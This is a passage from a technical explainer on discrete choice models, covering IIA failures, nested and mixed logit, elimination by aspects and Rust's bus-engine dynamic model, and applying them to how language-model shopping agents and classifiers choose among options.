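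In their data, the effect of price also depended on the message. Each percentage point of extra price lowered the log-odds of choosing the product by about 1.1 with no message, about 0.3 with the best-seller claim, and about 0.1 with the claim about buyers keeping the product. A standard logit model adds a fixed amount for each message but gives price the same coefficient throughout, so one such model should not cover all the messages. Buecheler and colleagues therefore found the 50% point separately for each message, without assuming any formula.

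### What the coefficients mean when IIA fails

Fitting a logit model produces coefficients whether or not the choices satisfy IIA. If they don't, the meaning of the coefficients depends on how the researchers collected the data. Allouah and colleagues assigned badges at random, so products with the "Overall Pick" badge did not otherwise differ systematically from the rest. Agents chose the badged products more often, and the badge caused that increase even if the logit model is wrong. The coefficient summarises the badge's effect, averaged over the pages they tested.

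The average can be badly wrong for other menus, as another of their experiments shows. They gave agents a page of eight listings that were identical except that one had a rating 0.1 stars higher. With a rating coefficient of 4.913, the logit model predicts that Claude Sonnet 4 would choose the better listing at most 19% of the time, but it did so 71% of the time. For GPT-4.1, the prediction is at most 25% and the result was about 85%.

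This probably happens for the same reason as in Savage's example of the bicycle with a bell. A small advantage can settle a choice between otherwise identical products, but it rarely does when the products differ in many ways.

Price shows the same pattern. In ACES, a 10% price increase lowered GPT-4.1's log-odds of choosing a product by about 0.15. In the matched pairs that Buecheler and colleagues used, with no message, the same increase would lower GPT-4o's log-odds by about 11. The models are different, but a gap this large suggests that a price coefficient depends on the kind of menu as much as on the model.

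A change in the menu that alters only the model's scale multiplies every coefficient by the same factor, so ratios of coefficients, such as willingness to pay, stay the same. The ratios do change if a new option makes one attribute matter more relative to another.

Predicted market shares are the least reliable result. When Allouah and colleagues showed agents a page of fitness watches, Claude Sonnet 4 chose the Fitbit Inspire 45% of the time. If the Fitbit sold out, the logit model would predict that every other watch's share would rise by 82%, regardless of how similar it was to the Fitbit. A retailer deciding which watches to stock would need to test the agent's choices without the Fitbit, or fit a model that accounts for similarity between products.

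## What to do when a test fails

If an agent's choices violate IIA, a plain logit model will mispredict what the agent chooses from some menus, such as, perhaps, one where a popular fitness watch has sold out. One response is to describe the agent with a richer model. This suits a retailer who wants to forecast what other people's shopping agents will buy and can't control them. The other is to change the agent, by changing how it receives its menus or training it further. This suits a developer, or someone who has delegated a decision and finds that the violation harms them.

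### Nested logit

A nested logit model groups the options into nests, such as cars and buses, and allows the random terms of options in the same nest to be correlated, as they are for the two buses. Each nest has a dissimilarity parameter, λ, between 0 and 1. *Logit models relaxing the iid hypothesis* explains that 1 − λ measures the correlation within the nest, and that the model becomes the plain logit if every λ is 1.

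With the scale set to 1, each nest has a weight:

W = (sum over options j in the nest of exp(V_j / λ))^λ

The probability of choosing any option from a nest is the nest's weight divided by the total weight of all nests. Each option in the nest gets a share of that probability proportional to exp(V_j / λ).

Suppose the car and both buses have a value of 0, and λ is 0.5 for the buses. The bus nest has a weight of 2^0.5, or 1.414, and the car has a weight of 1. The car's probability is therefore 1/2.414, or 0.414, and each bus gets half of the rest. Other values of λ give:

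| Dissimilarity λ | Car | Each bus |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (plain logit) | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| 0.5 | 0.414 | 0.293 |
| 0.1 | 0.483 | 0.259 |
| Near 0 | 0.500 | 0.250 |

The last row is the sensible answer to the bus problem, and Bierlaire, in *Nested logit*, reaches it as the limiting case.

The same calculation changes the forecast for the watches. Suppose the best seller has 45% of the choices, one similar watch has 10%, and dissimilar watches share the other 45%. If the best seller sells out, the plain logit predicts 18% for the similar watch and 82% for the rest. A nested logit that groups the two similar watches in a nest with a λ of 0.5 predicts 34% and 66%.

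Nested logit only partly relaxes IIA. Two options in the same nest keep the same ratio of choice probabilities on every menu. For options in different nests, *Generalized Extreme Value Models* notes that the ratio depends on what else is in those two nests, but not on any other nest. The model's forecasts will be wrong if the nests are wrong, but an experimenter can find the nests by checking which pairs of options keep their ratio as the menu changes.

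Finding λ may also take menus of three or more, because pairwise choices may not reveal how strongly the random terms are correlated.

Rajput and colleagues suggest fitting a nested logit to their results for Jev, the text classifier. The average shifts they measured after adding a paraphrase of the wrong label correspond to a λ of about 0.23, with the paraphrase having a slightly lower utility than the original wording. Two free parameters can match two averages exactly, so this fit doesn't test nested logit. Nested logit also can't explain why an unrelated news topic changed the odds between two banking labels, unless the topic shares a nest with one of them.

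Sometimes the best-fitting λ is above 1. The fitted model may then not be a random utility model, because adding an option can raise the probability of another. For example, suppose λ is 2 and an option has a probability of 0.10 against one rival. Adding an equally good option to its nest raises the original option's probability to 0.15.

### Mixed logit

A mixed logit model assumes that the values vary across people or occasions, and it averages the logit probabilities over those values. A population can therefore violate IIA even when each group within it satisfies IIA. Suppose half of commuters value the car 2 units above either bus, and the other half value it 2 units below. With one bus available, the population splits evenly between the car and the bus. When a second bus is added, the first group chooses the car 79% of the time and the second group 6%, for an average of 43%.

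This result is close to the nested logit's with a λ of 0.5, so we can't tell from the car's share alone whether commuters differ in their tastes or have correlated random terms. Mixed logit can approximate almost any random utility model. It can also produce a cycle in the majority choices from pairs, like the population described earlier, in which each member had a consistent ranking.

That flexibility requires more varied data. Seshadri and colleagues point out that even an equal mixture of two logit models can't be recovered from menus of a single size. The mixture that Chawla and colleagues fitted to language models' choices has this problem, because every menu was a pair.

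A mixture is also harder to interpret for a language model than for a population. The groups in a mixture fitted to a survey of commuters may correspond to real groups of people, but for a single language model they could be different standards that it applies on different occasions, or just a convenient way to fit its errors.

### Elimination by aspects

In elimination by aspects, Amos Tversky's theory from the clone test, each aspect, or feature, has a weight. At each step, the chooser considers the aspects that some but not all of the remaining options have, picks one with probability proportional to its weight, and discards the options without it.

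*Error Theory for Elimination by Aspects* (Kohli and Jedidi, 2015) works through Debreu's example of someone choosing among two recordings of a Beethoven symphony and one of a Debussy suite. Suppose the feature "Beethoven" has a weight of 6, "Debussy" has 5, and each Beethoven recording has a feature of its own, such as its orchestra, with a weight of 0.5. The weights add up to 12, so the person picks Debussy with probability 5/12, or about 0.417.

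The first Beethoven recording can win in two ways. The chooser may start with "Beethoven" (probability 0.5) and then pick that recording's orchestra over the other (0.5), or start with its orchestra (0.042). Its total probability is 0.292, and the Debussy is more likely to win than either Beethoven. But if the second Beethoven recording is unavailable, the first has a 0.565 chance of winning and the Debussy 0.435. Adding the second recording therefore reverses which of the other two is more likely to win, which can't happen under the plain logit.

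The theory also fits Savage's bicycle and pony. Suppose the pony and the bicycle each have a weight of 5 and the bell has a weight of 0.2. The child always takes the bicycle with the bell over the one without, because the bell is the only difference, but takes the bicycle with the bell over the pony only 51% of the time. This violates strong transitivity. Weak transitivity always holds under the theory, because the option with the larger total weight is more likely to win in any pair, which makes a cycle impossible.

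For decades, Tversky's theory of elimination by aspects did not explain where its randomness came from, which may be one reason analysts rarely used it. Kohli and Jedidi explained it by adding to each aspect's fixed value a random term with the type I extreme value distribution. The chooser draws these terms once per decision, ranks the aspects by their totals, and goes down the ranking, eliminating the options that lack each aspect. This produces the same choice probabilities as Tversky's procedure. The theory is therefore a logit model of aspects instead of options, and analysts can estimate it by adapting the usual maximum likelihood methods.

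The main difficulty with elimination by aspects is deciding what the aspects are. If the analyst doesn't know them, any group of options might share one, and ten options form 1,022 groups that leave at least one option out. For a numerical attribute like price, an aspect is a threshold, such as "costs less than $50". Elimination by aspects therefore has no coefficient per dollar and doesn't give a simple figure for willingness to pay. It may still describe some agents well, such as those that almost always took the recommended product once the prompt said that the user valued expert advice.

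### Letting values depend on the menu

None of these models can explain a decoy that makes another option more likely to be chosen, as long as λ is at most 1 in the nested logit. They are all random utility models with stable values, so adding an option can never raise the probability of choosing another. A model that allows for decoy effects has to let an option's value depend on the menu.

In the model by Seshadri and colleagues, options can raise or lower each other's values, so adding an option can make another more likely to be chosen. If A and B are equally good and a decoy with a value of −4 adds 1 to the value of B, B's probability rises from 0.50 to 0.73. The model can also produce cycles. Suppose A, B and C are equally good, but A gains 1 when B is present, B gains 1 when C is present, and C gains 1 when A is present. In pairwise choices, A then beats B, B beats C, and C beats A,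 each 73% of the time.

| Model | IIA can fail | An added option can raise another's probability | Pairwise choices can form a cycle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit | No | No | No |
| Nested logit (λ at most 1) | Yes | No | No |
| Mixed logit | Yes | No | Yes |
| Elimination by aspects | Yes | No | No |
| Menu-dependent values | Yes | Yes | Yes |

(The last column refers to the more likely choice in each pair.)

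Menu-dependent models have many parameters. Seshadri and colleagues fitted theirs to an experiment in which people saw three nature photographs and picked the one least like the other two. With 120 photographs, the full model has 14,279 free parameters, but the experiment had only 3,355 choices. They therefore also fitted smaller versions, which give each photograph two short lists of numbers, one for its own appeal and one for its effect on the others. With two numbers in each list, the model has 480 parameters. The smaller versions predicted held-out choices better than the full model, and both did better than plain and mixed logit. Mixed logit has trouble with this task because adding a second mountain makes people more likely to pick a beach.

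Every menu in that experiment had three photographs, so many sets of parameters fitted equally well. The researchers added a penalty on large parameters to select one set. The predictions can still be good, but the estimates of individual effects depend partly on that penalty.

The assumption that effects add up may also fail on long menus. If each added label independently shifted the log-odds by the same typical amount, adding 253 labels would shift them about 11 times as much as adding two. In Jev, the shift from unrelated labels grew only about fourfold.

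*DeepHalo* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) relaxes this assumption with a neural network that also lets pairs and larger groups of options jointly affect an option's value. For example, a compromise effect might raise the middle option's value only when both extreme options are present. The analyst controls the model's complexity by setting the maximum group size.

They compared it to a plain logit and to a model with only one-to-one effects. The table converts their published results into the typical probability that each model gave to the option people actually chose, in data held out from fitting:

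| Data | Logit | One-to-one effects | DeepHalo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hotel bookings | 0.461 | 0.469 | 0.473 |
| Travel to shops, San Francisco area | 0.178 | 0.208 | 0.217 |
| Travel to work, San Francisco area | 0.387 | 0.442 | 0.446 |

Most of the improvement came from the one-to-one effects. A version of DeepHalo that allowed joint effects from at most two other options fitted the shopping trips almost as well as the unrestricted version.

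A better fit doesn't always come from menu effects, though. On a survey of 81,086 trips in London, the typical probability given to the chosen option rose from 0.42 with the logit to 0.51 with RUMnet, a neural network whose values do not depend on the menu. DeepHalo, which allows menu effects, reached 0.53, so most of the gain came from a more flexible formula for each option's value.

Menu-dependent models are also hard to interpret, because an analyst can infer from choices only how the menu changes the difference between two options' values. Zhang and colleagues use an invented example in which people choose Coke and 7-Up equally often when those are the only drinks. When Pepsi is added, 49% choose Pepsi, 1% choose Coke and 50% choose 7-Up. In DeepHalo, this means that Pepsi lowers the value of Coke relative to 7-Up. A nested logit with both colas in one nest and a λ near zero fits the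 same figures while keeping each drink's value fixed. In that model, people who want a cola nearly always prefer Pepsi. An analyst should therefore try the simpler models first, and use menu-dependent values where an added option raises another's probability or the simpler models predict badly.

### Averaging over orders

The simplest way to change an agent's choices is to average its log-odds over different orders of the options, as researchers do in tests, and take the option with the highest average. This needs no training and removes position bias under the conditions described earlier. Two options require two requests, one for each order. Eight options have 40,320 possible orders, but eight rotations are enough to put every option in every position once.

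Rajput and colleagues recommend averaging over both orders and repeated requests whenever the probabilities matter, since about 1% of Jev's top choices changed between identical requests. Averaging did not remove the effect of which options Jev was offered. Rajput and colleagues also advise users to remove near-duplicates from a list, avoid padding it with unrelated options, and choose new probability thresholds whenever it changes.

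### Scoring each option separately

An agent that judges each option separately can't react to the rest of the menu, because it never sees it. Rajput and colleagues asked Jev a separate yes-or-no question about each label and compared the probabilities of "yes". Adding labels, up to a total of 128, typically changed the log of the ratio between two of these probabilities by no more than 0.02. If each option's score stays the same across menus, always choosing the option with the highest score also rules out cycles.

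But the label with the highest probability of "yes" was correct 8.7 percentage points less often than Jev's choice from the full list. With 128 options, it was correct 69.3% of the time, compared with 84.9% for the choice from the full list. Ties explain little of the 8.7-point gap, which was still about 7 points when the researchers counted every tie that included the right label as correct.

A likely reason is that separate questions leave out a useful comparison. "Card not working" may seem a good description of a customer's message until "card payment declined" appears beside it. Rajput and colleagues recommend using the full list to pick an answer and separate questions when scores must be comparable across lists.

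The effect of adding a clone also depends on how the user uses the scores. If the user converts them into probabilities that add up to one, as Kev-4B does, a clone lowers the probability of every other option. In Kev-4B, adding a paraphrase of the wrong label lowered the log-odds of the correct label against the two wrong wordings combined by 0.56. The plain logit predicts a drop of 0.69.

Rajput and colleagues suggest several ways to combine the two methods, such as using the yes-or-no scores only to settle close calls, or averaging choices over random subsets of the list. They have not yet tested these suggestions.

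### Training for consistency

Developers can also train a model to choose consistently. In the experiment described earlier, Buchanan and Foster trained the smaller Llama 3.1 towards one of two levels of risk aversion, 0.0001 (nearly neutral towards risk) or 0.0045. Their first objective only brought the model's log-odds closer to those of a chooser with that level of risk aversion.

With this simple objective, the models learned the target preferences but still reacted to irrelevant options. The researchers then added penalties for several kinds of inconsistency:

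- giving identical portfolios different probabilities, or changing the choice when the portfolios swap places
- changing the log-odds of A against B when a third portfolio, worse than both, joins the menu in any of the six possible orders
- having log-odds that do not add up across three pairs, so that those for A over B plus those for B over C differ from those for A over C

The last penalty is stricter than a ban on cycles, because adding log-odds is a requirement of the logit model.

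The table compares the two objectives. As before, the shift in points of return is the change in log-odds implied by the IIA index, divided by the scale:

| Version of Llama 3.1 (8B) | IIA index | Scale | Shift in points of return | Transitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 0.920 | 0.039 | 4.1 | 0.994 |
| Target 0.0001, simple objective | 0.355 | 0.733 | 2.1 | 1.000 |
| Target 0.0001, with penalties | 0.948 | 1.001 | 0.1 | 1.000 |
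| Target 0.0045, simple objective | 0.587 | 0.660 | 1.3 | 0.999 |
| Target 0.0045, with penalties | 0.800 | 0.719 | 0.6 | 0.958 |

The index understates the training's success because the original model's high score came mainly from its weak responses. The added portfolio's effect fell from 4.1 points of return to 0.6 for one target and 0.1 for the other.

The penalties may not account for all of the improvement over the simple objective. For the lower target, the researchers also used more training menus, trained for longer and changed how they set the scale. The comparison for the higher target involved fewer other changes, and the gain there was smaller.

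For the higher target, transitivity also fell, from 0.999 to 0.958, so 5 of 120 scored triples formed a cycle. A score of 0.999 isn't possible with only 120 triples, so the two tests probably used different sets. The penalty on three pairs may also have been inactive, because training dropped any penalty without matching examples, and the researchers' description of this model's training menus lists no matching triples.

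### Consistency and decisiveness

The three copies of Llama 3.1 that Buchanan and Foster trained at different scales all had the penalties and the lower target. The higher the scale, the more the added portfolio affected choices, even when measured in points of return:

| Target scale | IIA index | Shift in log-odds | Shift in points of return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.948 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 0.857 | 0.29 | 0.14 |
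| 4 | 0.496 | 1.11 | 0.28 |

Buchanan and Foster suggest that a model trained at a larger scale is more sensitive to the details of each option, so adding a third option changes how it evaluates the other two.

A developer who wants a decisive agent may therefore do better to train it at a scale of 1 and then lower the temperature. A temperature of 0.25 multiplies every log-odds by four, so the first model would choose about as decisively as the third. Its log-odds shift would be about 0.41, compared with the third model's 1.11.

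### Beyond the training menus

Buchanan and Foster tested the trained models on new menus that were very similar to the training menus. The training portfolios had expected returns from 2% to 26% and standard deviations from 10% to 80%. The test portfolios all fell within those ranges, with expected returns from 2% to 18% and standard deviations from 10% to 55%. Good results on these menus show that the models had not merely memorised the training examples, but not that they would choose consistently between hotel rooms or job candidates.

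The wording of the question could also matter. The published tests of other wordings cover only the original models, and one wording cut the original Llama's estimated risk aversion by a factor of 60. The trained models answered with a single token, and Buchanan and Foster leave open whether preferences measured this way persist through longer reasoning or apply to other economic decisions.

The fall in transitivity is some reason for caution, because even among portfolios, a model that became less sensitive to added options did not become more consistent in its choices between pairs. The training also covered only one kind of added option, a portfolio worse than both original options. It did not specifically teach the models how to treat a clone, or a decoy worse than only one of them.

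If a system scores each option without the others in its input, adding options can't change the existing scores in any domain, although its accuracy may still vary between domains.

A developer could check whether training carries over by running the same tests on a different task before and after training, with new wording, labels and menu lengths. The tests should include menus where the added option gives relevant information, such as an offer that suggests the seller is dishonest, to check that the model has not learned to ignore every added option.

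## Recovering goals from sequences of decisions

The estimates of risk aversion and willingness to pay described earlier treat each decision as if it had no effect on later ones, but many decisions do, such as those an agent makes when managing someone's savings over several years.

Suppose a student turns down a job paying $40,000 a year to stay at university, probably because they expect the degree to lead to a better job. Someone who modelled this as a one-off choice would infer that the student values a year of lectures at more than $40,000. Their model would also predict no change in the student's choice if graduate salaries fell, and it would probably be wrong.

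A model that treats each decision separately is good enough when the choice doesn't affect what follows. Ransom notes in *Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* that if every action leads to the same expected future value, that value cancels out when the actions are compared. Otherwise, the log-odds of choosing one action over another combine present and future benefits, and the analyst has to separate them.

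### States, payoffs and value functions

Models that do this are called dynamic discrete choice models. The state, x, is everything about the current situation that affects present and future payoffs, such as the mileage on a bus engine. The immediate payoff, u, is what an action brings in the current period. The discount factor, d, is the weight given today to a payoff one period from now. If a period is a month and d is 0.9, a payoff of 10 next month counts as 9 now, and a payoff of 10 in two months counts as 8.1.

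The value function, V(x), gives the expected total of all discounted payoffs from state x onwards, for someone who always chooses the best action. The long-run value of action j is then

v_j(x) = u_j(x) + d × (expected V in the next state)

Suppose keeping an old engine is 3 units better this month than replacing it, but leads to a state worth 10 instead of 12. With a discount factor d of 0.9, the long-run advantage of keeping it is 3 − 0.9 × 2, or 1.2.

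As in the one-off model, each action also has a random term, which is redrawn every period. If these terms have the distribution used in the logit model ("logit noise"), the logit formula applies with long-run values in place of immediate ones. The scale is 1 throughout this section.

### Harold Zurcher's buses

The standard example comes from *Optimal Replacement of GMC Bus Engines* (Rust, 1987). Harold Zurcher was in charge of maintenance at the bus company in Madison, Wisconsin. Each month he could keep a bus's engine or replace it. A replacement cost about $7,500 on average for the older buses in the study and $9,500 for the newer ones. Keeping an engine longer postponed that expense but risked higher repair bills and breakdowns. Rust had ten years of monthly records and fitted the model to 104 buses.

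If mileage were all that mattered, the best policy would replace every engine of a given type at the same mileage. The company's records show engines being replaced at anywhere from 82,400 to 387,300 miles. Rust therefore assumed that Zurcher also knew things the records left out, such as a driver's report that a bus was running badly or a shortage of workshop space. The random terms stand for this information. Rust made them part of the decision problem, so the manager in the model plans ahead knowing that such surprises will occur.

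To estimate the model, Rust divided mileage into 90 states, each covering 5,000 miles, and used two nested searches. The outer search tries a replacement cost and a rate at which running costs rise with mileage. For each such pair, the inner search calculates the values of all 90 states. It has to calculate them together, because each state's value depends on those of the states that may follow it. A simple method is to start with arbitrary values, use them to calculate new ones, and repeat until they stop changing, though Rust used a faster one. The outer search then calculates how probable the recorded decisions are under that pair and tries another.

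With about 16,000 monthly records, each guess took four minutes on an IBM PC, so a search that needed 100 guesses would have taken nearly seven hours. Adding a second state variable with 90 possible values would have made the search much slower, because the number of states would have grown from 90 to 8,100.

Rust estimated the model once with a monthly discount factor of 0.9999 and once with a discount factor of zero, which describes a myopic manager who ignores the future. For the 37 older buses, the forward-looking estimates imply that monthly running costs rose by about $1.70 for every 5,000 miles, while the myopic estimates imply about $70. At 300,000 miles, an engine would then cost about $100 a month more to run than a new one in the forward-looking model, and over $4,000 more in the myopic model. The costs are so much higher in the myopic model because its manager counts only what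 a new engine saves in the current month.

The forward-looking estimates also explained why Zurcher replaced engines in the newer buses 57,600 miles earlier on average, even though they cost about 25% more to replace. According to the estimates, their running costs rose more than twice as fast as those of the older buses.

The two models predict the same number of replacements at the price the company paid for parts. The myopic model predicts more replacements than the other if parts are cheaper than that, and fewer if they are more expensive. Prices had hardly changed over the ten years, so the records could not show directly which forecast was better.

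The statistical evidence that Zurcher looked ahead is moderate. Rust's test against the myopic model gave a p-value of 0.029 for the newer buses and 0.053 for the older ones. In *Was Harold Zurcher Myopic After All?* (2021), Ferrall rebuilt the data for the older buses from the original files and got 0.078. In a later version (2023), Ferrall repeated all six of Rust's main tests and found essentially the same p-values.

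### Hotz and Miller's shortcut

Hotz and Miller's 1993 method avoids Rust's inner search. If people choose what is best for them, the analyst can work backwards from their choice probabilities to the long-run values.

With logit noise, the log-odds of two actions in any state equal the difference in their long-run values:

ln(p_j(x) / p_k(x)) = v_j(x) − v_k(x)

The left side comes directly from the observed choices. To split the right side into present and future, the analyst also needs the value of the states that may come next. Under logit noise this is

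V(x) = ln(sum_j exp(v_j(x))) + 0.577

where 0.577 is the average of a random term. The sum is also the denominator of the logit formula, so p_k(x) is exp(v_k(x)) divided by that sum. Taking logarithms gives, for any action k,

V(x) = v_k(x) − ln p_k(x) + 0.577

The term −ln p_k(x) is the benefit of being free to choose instead of having to take action k. A manager who would replace an engine only 5% of the time loses 3.0 units on average by having to replace it, while one who would replace it 90% of the time loses only 0.1.

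Now let K stand for keeping an engine and R for replacing it. Replacing resets the state, because next month's engine is new whatever the mileage was before. If a replacement also costs the same at any mileage, v_R is the same in every state. It therefore cancels when we compare the two possible futures:

V(next if kept) − V(reset) = ln pR(reset) − ln pR(next if kept)

Putting this into the difference between v_K and v_R gives

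ln(pK/pR) = uK − uR + d [ln pR(reset) − ln pR(next if kept)]

Apart from the payoffs and the discount factor, everything in this equation can be estimated directly from records of states and actions. The analyst proceeds in three steps:

1. Estimate the probability of each action in each state, and the probability of each next state after each action.
2. Convert the choice probabilities into differences in long-run value, and calculate the future term in the square brackets.
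3. Subtract d times the future term from the log-odds, and fit a formula for the immediate payoffs to what is left.

When the next state is uncertain, the analyst averages ln pR over the possible next states. Among Rust's older buses, for example, when Zurcher kept an engine, its mileage stayed in the same 5,000-mile step 39% of the time, moved up one step 60% of the time, and moved up two steps about 1% of the time.

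### A keep-or-replace example

Suppose a manager replaces 5% of new engines each month, 20% of used ones and 40% of worn ones. If the manager keeps an engine, a new one becomes used the next month, a used one becomes worn, and a worn one stays worn. The discount factor is 0.9.

For a used engine, the log-odds of keeping it are ln(0.8/0.2), or 1.386. The future term is ln 0.05 − ln 0.4, or −2.079, and multiplying by 0.9 gives −1.872. Subtracting this from the log-odds gives the immediate advantage of keeping the engine, 1.386 + 1.872 = 3.258.

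A one-off model would estimate the immediate advantage of keeping the engine at 1.386, which is too low because it ignores the drawback of having a worn engine next month. A manager who keeps the engine 80% of the time despite that drawback must save a lot by doing so now. If the company planned to scrap the bus at the end of the month, the engine's condition next month would no longer matter. The dynamic model predicts that the manager would then keep the engine 96% of the time, while the one-off model would still predict 80%.

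The same calculation for all three states gives:

| Engine | Probability of replacing | Advantage of keeping, one-off model | Advantage of keeping, dynamic model |
|---|---|---|---|
| New | 0.05 | 2.944 | 4.192 |
| Used | 0.20 | 1.386 | 3.258 |
| Worn | 0.40 | 0.405 | 2.277 |

In the third step, the analyst fits a formula to the last column. The advantage falls by 0.93 from new to used and by 0.98 from used to worn, so a straight line fits well. If a new engine costs nothing to run, replacing an engine costs about 4.2 units, and running costs rise by about 0.96 at each stage.

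The analyst can use these payoffs to forecast the effect of a change in conditions. Suppose replacing an engine permanently becomes one unit more expensive. The one-off model predicts that the manager will replace 20% of worn engines each month instead of 40%, while the dynamic model predicts 24%. The drop is smaller in the dynamic model because a manager who puts off a replacement will have to pay the higher price later. Rust's myopic model was likewise more sensitive to price than his dynamic one. Such a forecast requires solving the decision problem, but only once for each change.

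### Problems without a reset

The formula is simple because replacing an engine makes its history irrelevant. An action that ends the decision problem simplifies the formula in a similar way. Hotz and Miller's study of sterilisation used a 1975 US survey of married couples, who could also choose temporary contraception or none. Sterilisation ends the couple's decision problem, so its long-run value depends only on the family they already have.

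In their full model, the payoffs depended on the children's ages, so the number of states was very large. If a couple may or may not have a child in each of 20 years, there are over a million possible family histories. Solving such a problem again for every guess would have been too slow on the computers of the time.

*A simulation estimator for dynamic models of discrete choice* (Hotz, Miller and colleagues, 1994) extended the method to problems that have neither a reset nor a final action. It did this by simulating what might happen after each action.

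Another approach is to find two sequences of actions that lead to the same state. Arcidiacono and Miller (2007), in *CCP Estimation of Dynamic Discrete Choice Models with Unobserved Heterogeneity*, use the example of a woman whose earnings depend on her work experience and on whether she worked last year. She could work this year and then stay at home for two years, or stay at home this year, work next year, and stay at home the year after. Either way, after three years she has one more year of experience and did not work in the last year. Her expected payoffs from then on are the same and cancel when the two sequences are compared, so the analyst needs choice probabilities for only the next two years.

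### Where IIA enters

The first step of the derivation assumes IIA because it makes the log-odds of two actions depend only on their long-run values. The formula for V relies on logit noise, so near copies of an option cause errors here too.

Suppose a second workshop will offer the same replacement at the same price, but only next month, and the manager already knows this. The offer is worth nothing to the manager, who can get the same job done at the first workshop. But the logit model gives the second workshop its own random term, which counts as another chance of a good outcome. This raises the value of having a worn engine next month by ln 1.4, or 0.34, and that of having a new one by only ln 1.05, or 0.05. The model therefore predicts that the manager will keep a used engine 84% of the time this month, up from 80%, so the mistake in the red bus and blue bus example affects a decision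 made before the second workshop's offer is available.

A change in today's log-odds can be reasonable, though. If the second workshop were cheaper, the manager would have a good reason to wait. A test of IIA in a sequence of decisions therefore has to add an option without changing what the original actions lead to.

Hotz and Miller proved that choice probabilities determine the differences in long-run value for any noise distribution with a well-defined density, as long as the analyst knows the distribution, so the general method does not require logit noise. Other distributions usually need more complicated formulas, but Arcidiacono and Miller show that the future term stays the same under a nested logit if the action that resets the state is in a nest of its own. The analyst could then group several similar ways of keeping an engine, such as a light service and a full one, in one nest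 without assuming that their random terms are independent.

### Errors in the first step

The shortcut treats estimated choice probabilities as the true ones, so errors in them carry over to the estimated payoffs. As with one-off choices, rare actions cause the most trouble. If the manager replaces 5% of new engines, a sample of 20 decisions about new engines has a 36% chance of containing no replacements. The estimated probability of replacement is then zero, and its logarithm is undefined.

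Larger samples still produce some bias, because errors in the two directions don't cancel. If the true probability is 0.05, an estimate of 0.03 lowers the logarithm by 0.51, while an estimate of 0.07 raises it by only 0.34. With 100 decisions in each state, the estimated advantage of keeping a used engine would be about 0.1 too high on average. Random error is larger, with a standard error of about 0.4 from the uncertainty about new engines alone.

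Analysts can reduce random error by pooling decisions from similar states, for instance from engines with nearly the same mileage. But pooling introduces bias if people behave differently in those states. Hotz and Miller show how to correct for this bias in large samples.

Solving the whole problem, as Rust did, makes better use of sparse data because the model links the choice probabilities in all the states. It can sometimes work when the data cover only the first few periods of a longer problem, whereas Hotz and Miller's method also needs data on the later states. The full solution can fill in the missing periods only if the analyst's assumptions about them are right.

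With plenty of data, the two methods give nearly the same results. econirl's *Bus engine replacement*, a software benchmark, simulated 500 buses for 80 periods with 20 levels of mileage. The true replacement cost was 2, and running costs rose by 0.01 per level. Over three simulations, the average estimates were:

| Method | Replacement cost | Rise in running cost per level | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
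| True value | 2.000 | 0.010 | |
| Full solution | 2.011 | 0.012 | 4.2 seconds |
| Hotz and Miller's method | 2.008 | 0.011 | 3.2 seconds |

With modern software, the shortcut saves little time on a problem this small, but it matters more for complicated problems. *Dynamic Discrete-Continuous Choice Models* (Bruneel-Zupanc, 2025) extends the two-step method to people who choose an action and an amount together, such as whether to work and how much to spend. Even in a simple test case, the extended method ran hundreds of times faster than the best alternative that solves the whole problem.

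The benchmark also included GLADIUS, a neural-network method. Its choice probabilities were almost as accurate as those from the other two methods, but its estimate of the rise in running costs per level was 0.029, nearly three times the true figure. A model can therefore predict choices well in familiar conditions even when its estimates of the underlying payoffs are wrong.

### Hidden types

Hotz and Miller's original method also assumes that the analyst observes every lasting feature of the state. Suppose half of a company's buses run on hilly routes, where the manager replaces 50% of engines each month, and half on flat routes, where the manager replaces 10%. The records don't include the route. In the first month, the manager replaces 30% of all engines. Most of the original engines that remain are on flat routes, so the manager replaces only 24% of the remaining engines in the second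 month and 19% of those still left in the third.

On each kind of route, the replacement rate stayed the same as engines aged. An analyst who pooled all the buses would see the rate fall with engine age and might conclude that older engines were cheaper to run.

Rust found signs of a similar problem with the model's assumption that, once mileage is known, last month's decision doesn't help predict this month's. A test rejected this assumption for the newer buses but not for the older ones. Rust suggested that lasting differences between individual buses might explain the rejection.

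*Conditional Choice Probability Estimation of Dynamic Discrete Choice Models With Unobserved Heterogeneity* (Arcidiacono and Miller, 2011) adapts the shortcut to allow for hidden types. The method starts with a guess about how common each type is and how it chooses. It then uses each bus's history to calculate the probability that the bus belongs to each type. If the manager in the example keeps an engine for three months, the probability that the bus is on a hilly route falls from 50% to 15%. The method then counts that bus as 15% hilly and 85% flat when it re-estimates the choice probabilities and payoffs. It repeats these steps until the estimates barely change.

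A hidden type can be permanent, or it can change over time, like the level of demand in a local market. In simulations, the method was fast and its estimates were precise. In the 2007 version of their paper, which used simulated data on teenagers' schooling and drug use and on firms entering and leaving markets, the estimates were almost as precise as those from slower methods.

Finding hidden types requires several observations of each decision maker, since you can't tell from one decision whether a bus is on a hilly route or the manager had an unusual month. Bruneel-Zupanc's proof, for example, requires more than six observations per person.

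### What choices cannot reveal

Even unlimited data on choices and states are not enough to identify the payoffs. Magnac and Thesmar (2002) proved in *Identifying Dynamic Discrete Decision Processes* that the analyst must first fix the discount factor, the distribution of the noise, and the present and future payoffs of one reference action. Only one set of payoffs for the other actions then fits the data. If the analyst fixes these differently, another set fits equally well.

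The discount factor usually matters most. In the keep-or-replace example, each row of this table is consistent with exactly the same choices:

| Discount factor | Immediate advantage of keeping a used engine |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.386 |
| 0.5 | 2.426 |
| 0.9 | 3.258 |
| 0.99 | 3.445 |

The first row describes a myopic manager, who ignores the future. As Magnac and Thesmar note, a myopic model with the right payoffs can therefore reproduce any pattern of choices that a forward-looking model can. But the two models can make different forecasts when conditions change, as they did when the price of a replacement changed.

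Rust's results show the same problem in real data. When Rust assumed that running costs rose linearly with mileage, the forward-looking model fitted the older buses better than the myopic one by 1.9 units of log-likelihood. With a more flexible three-coefficient curve, the difference shrank to 0.1. With no restriction on the curve, the two models fitted equally well.

The evidence that Zurcher looked ahead therefore comes partly from other information. The myopic model implies that running costs rose by $70 a month for every 5,000 miles, which is implausible. Rust also showed Zurcher several estimated curves of the monthly chance of replacement and asked which best described the company's decisions. Zurcher chose those that levelled off at 7% or 8% after 350,000 miles, whereas the myopic model's curve rose above 20%.

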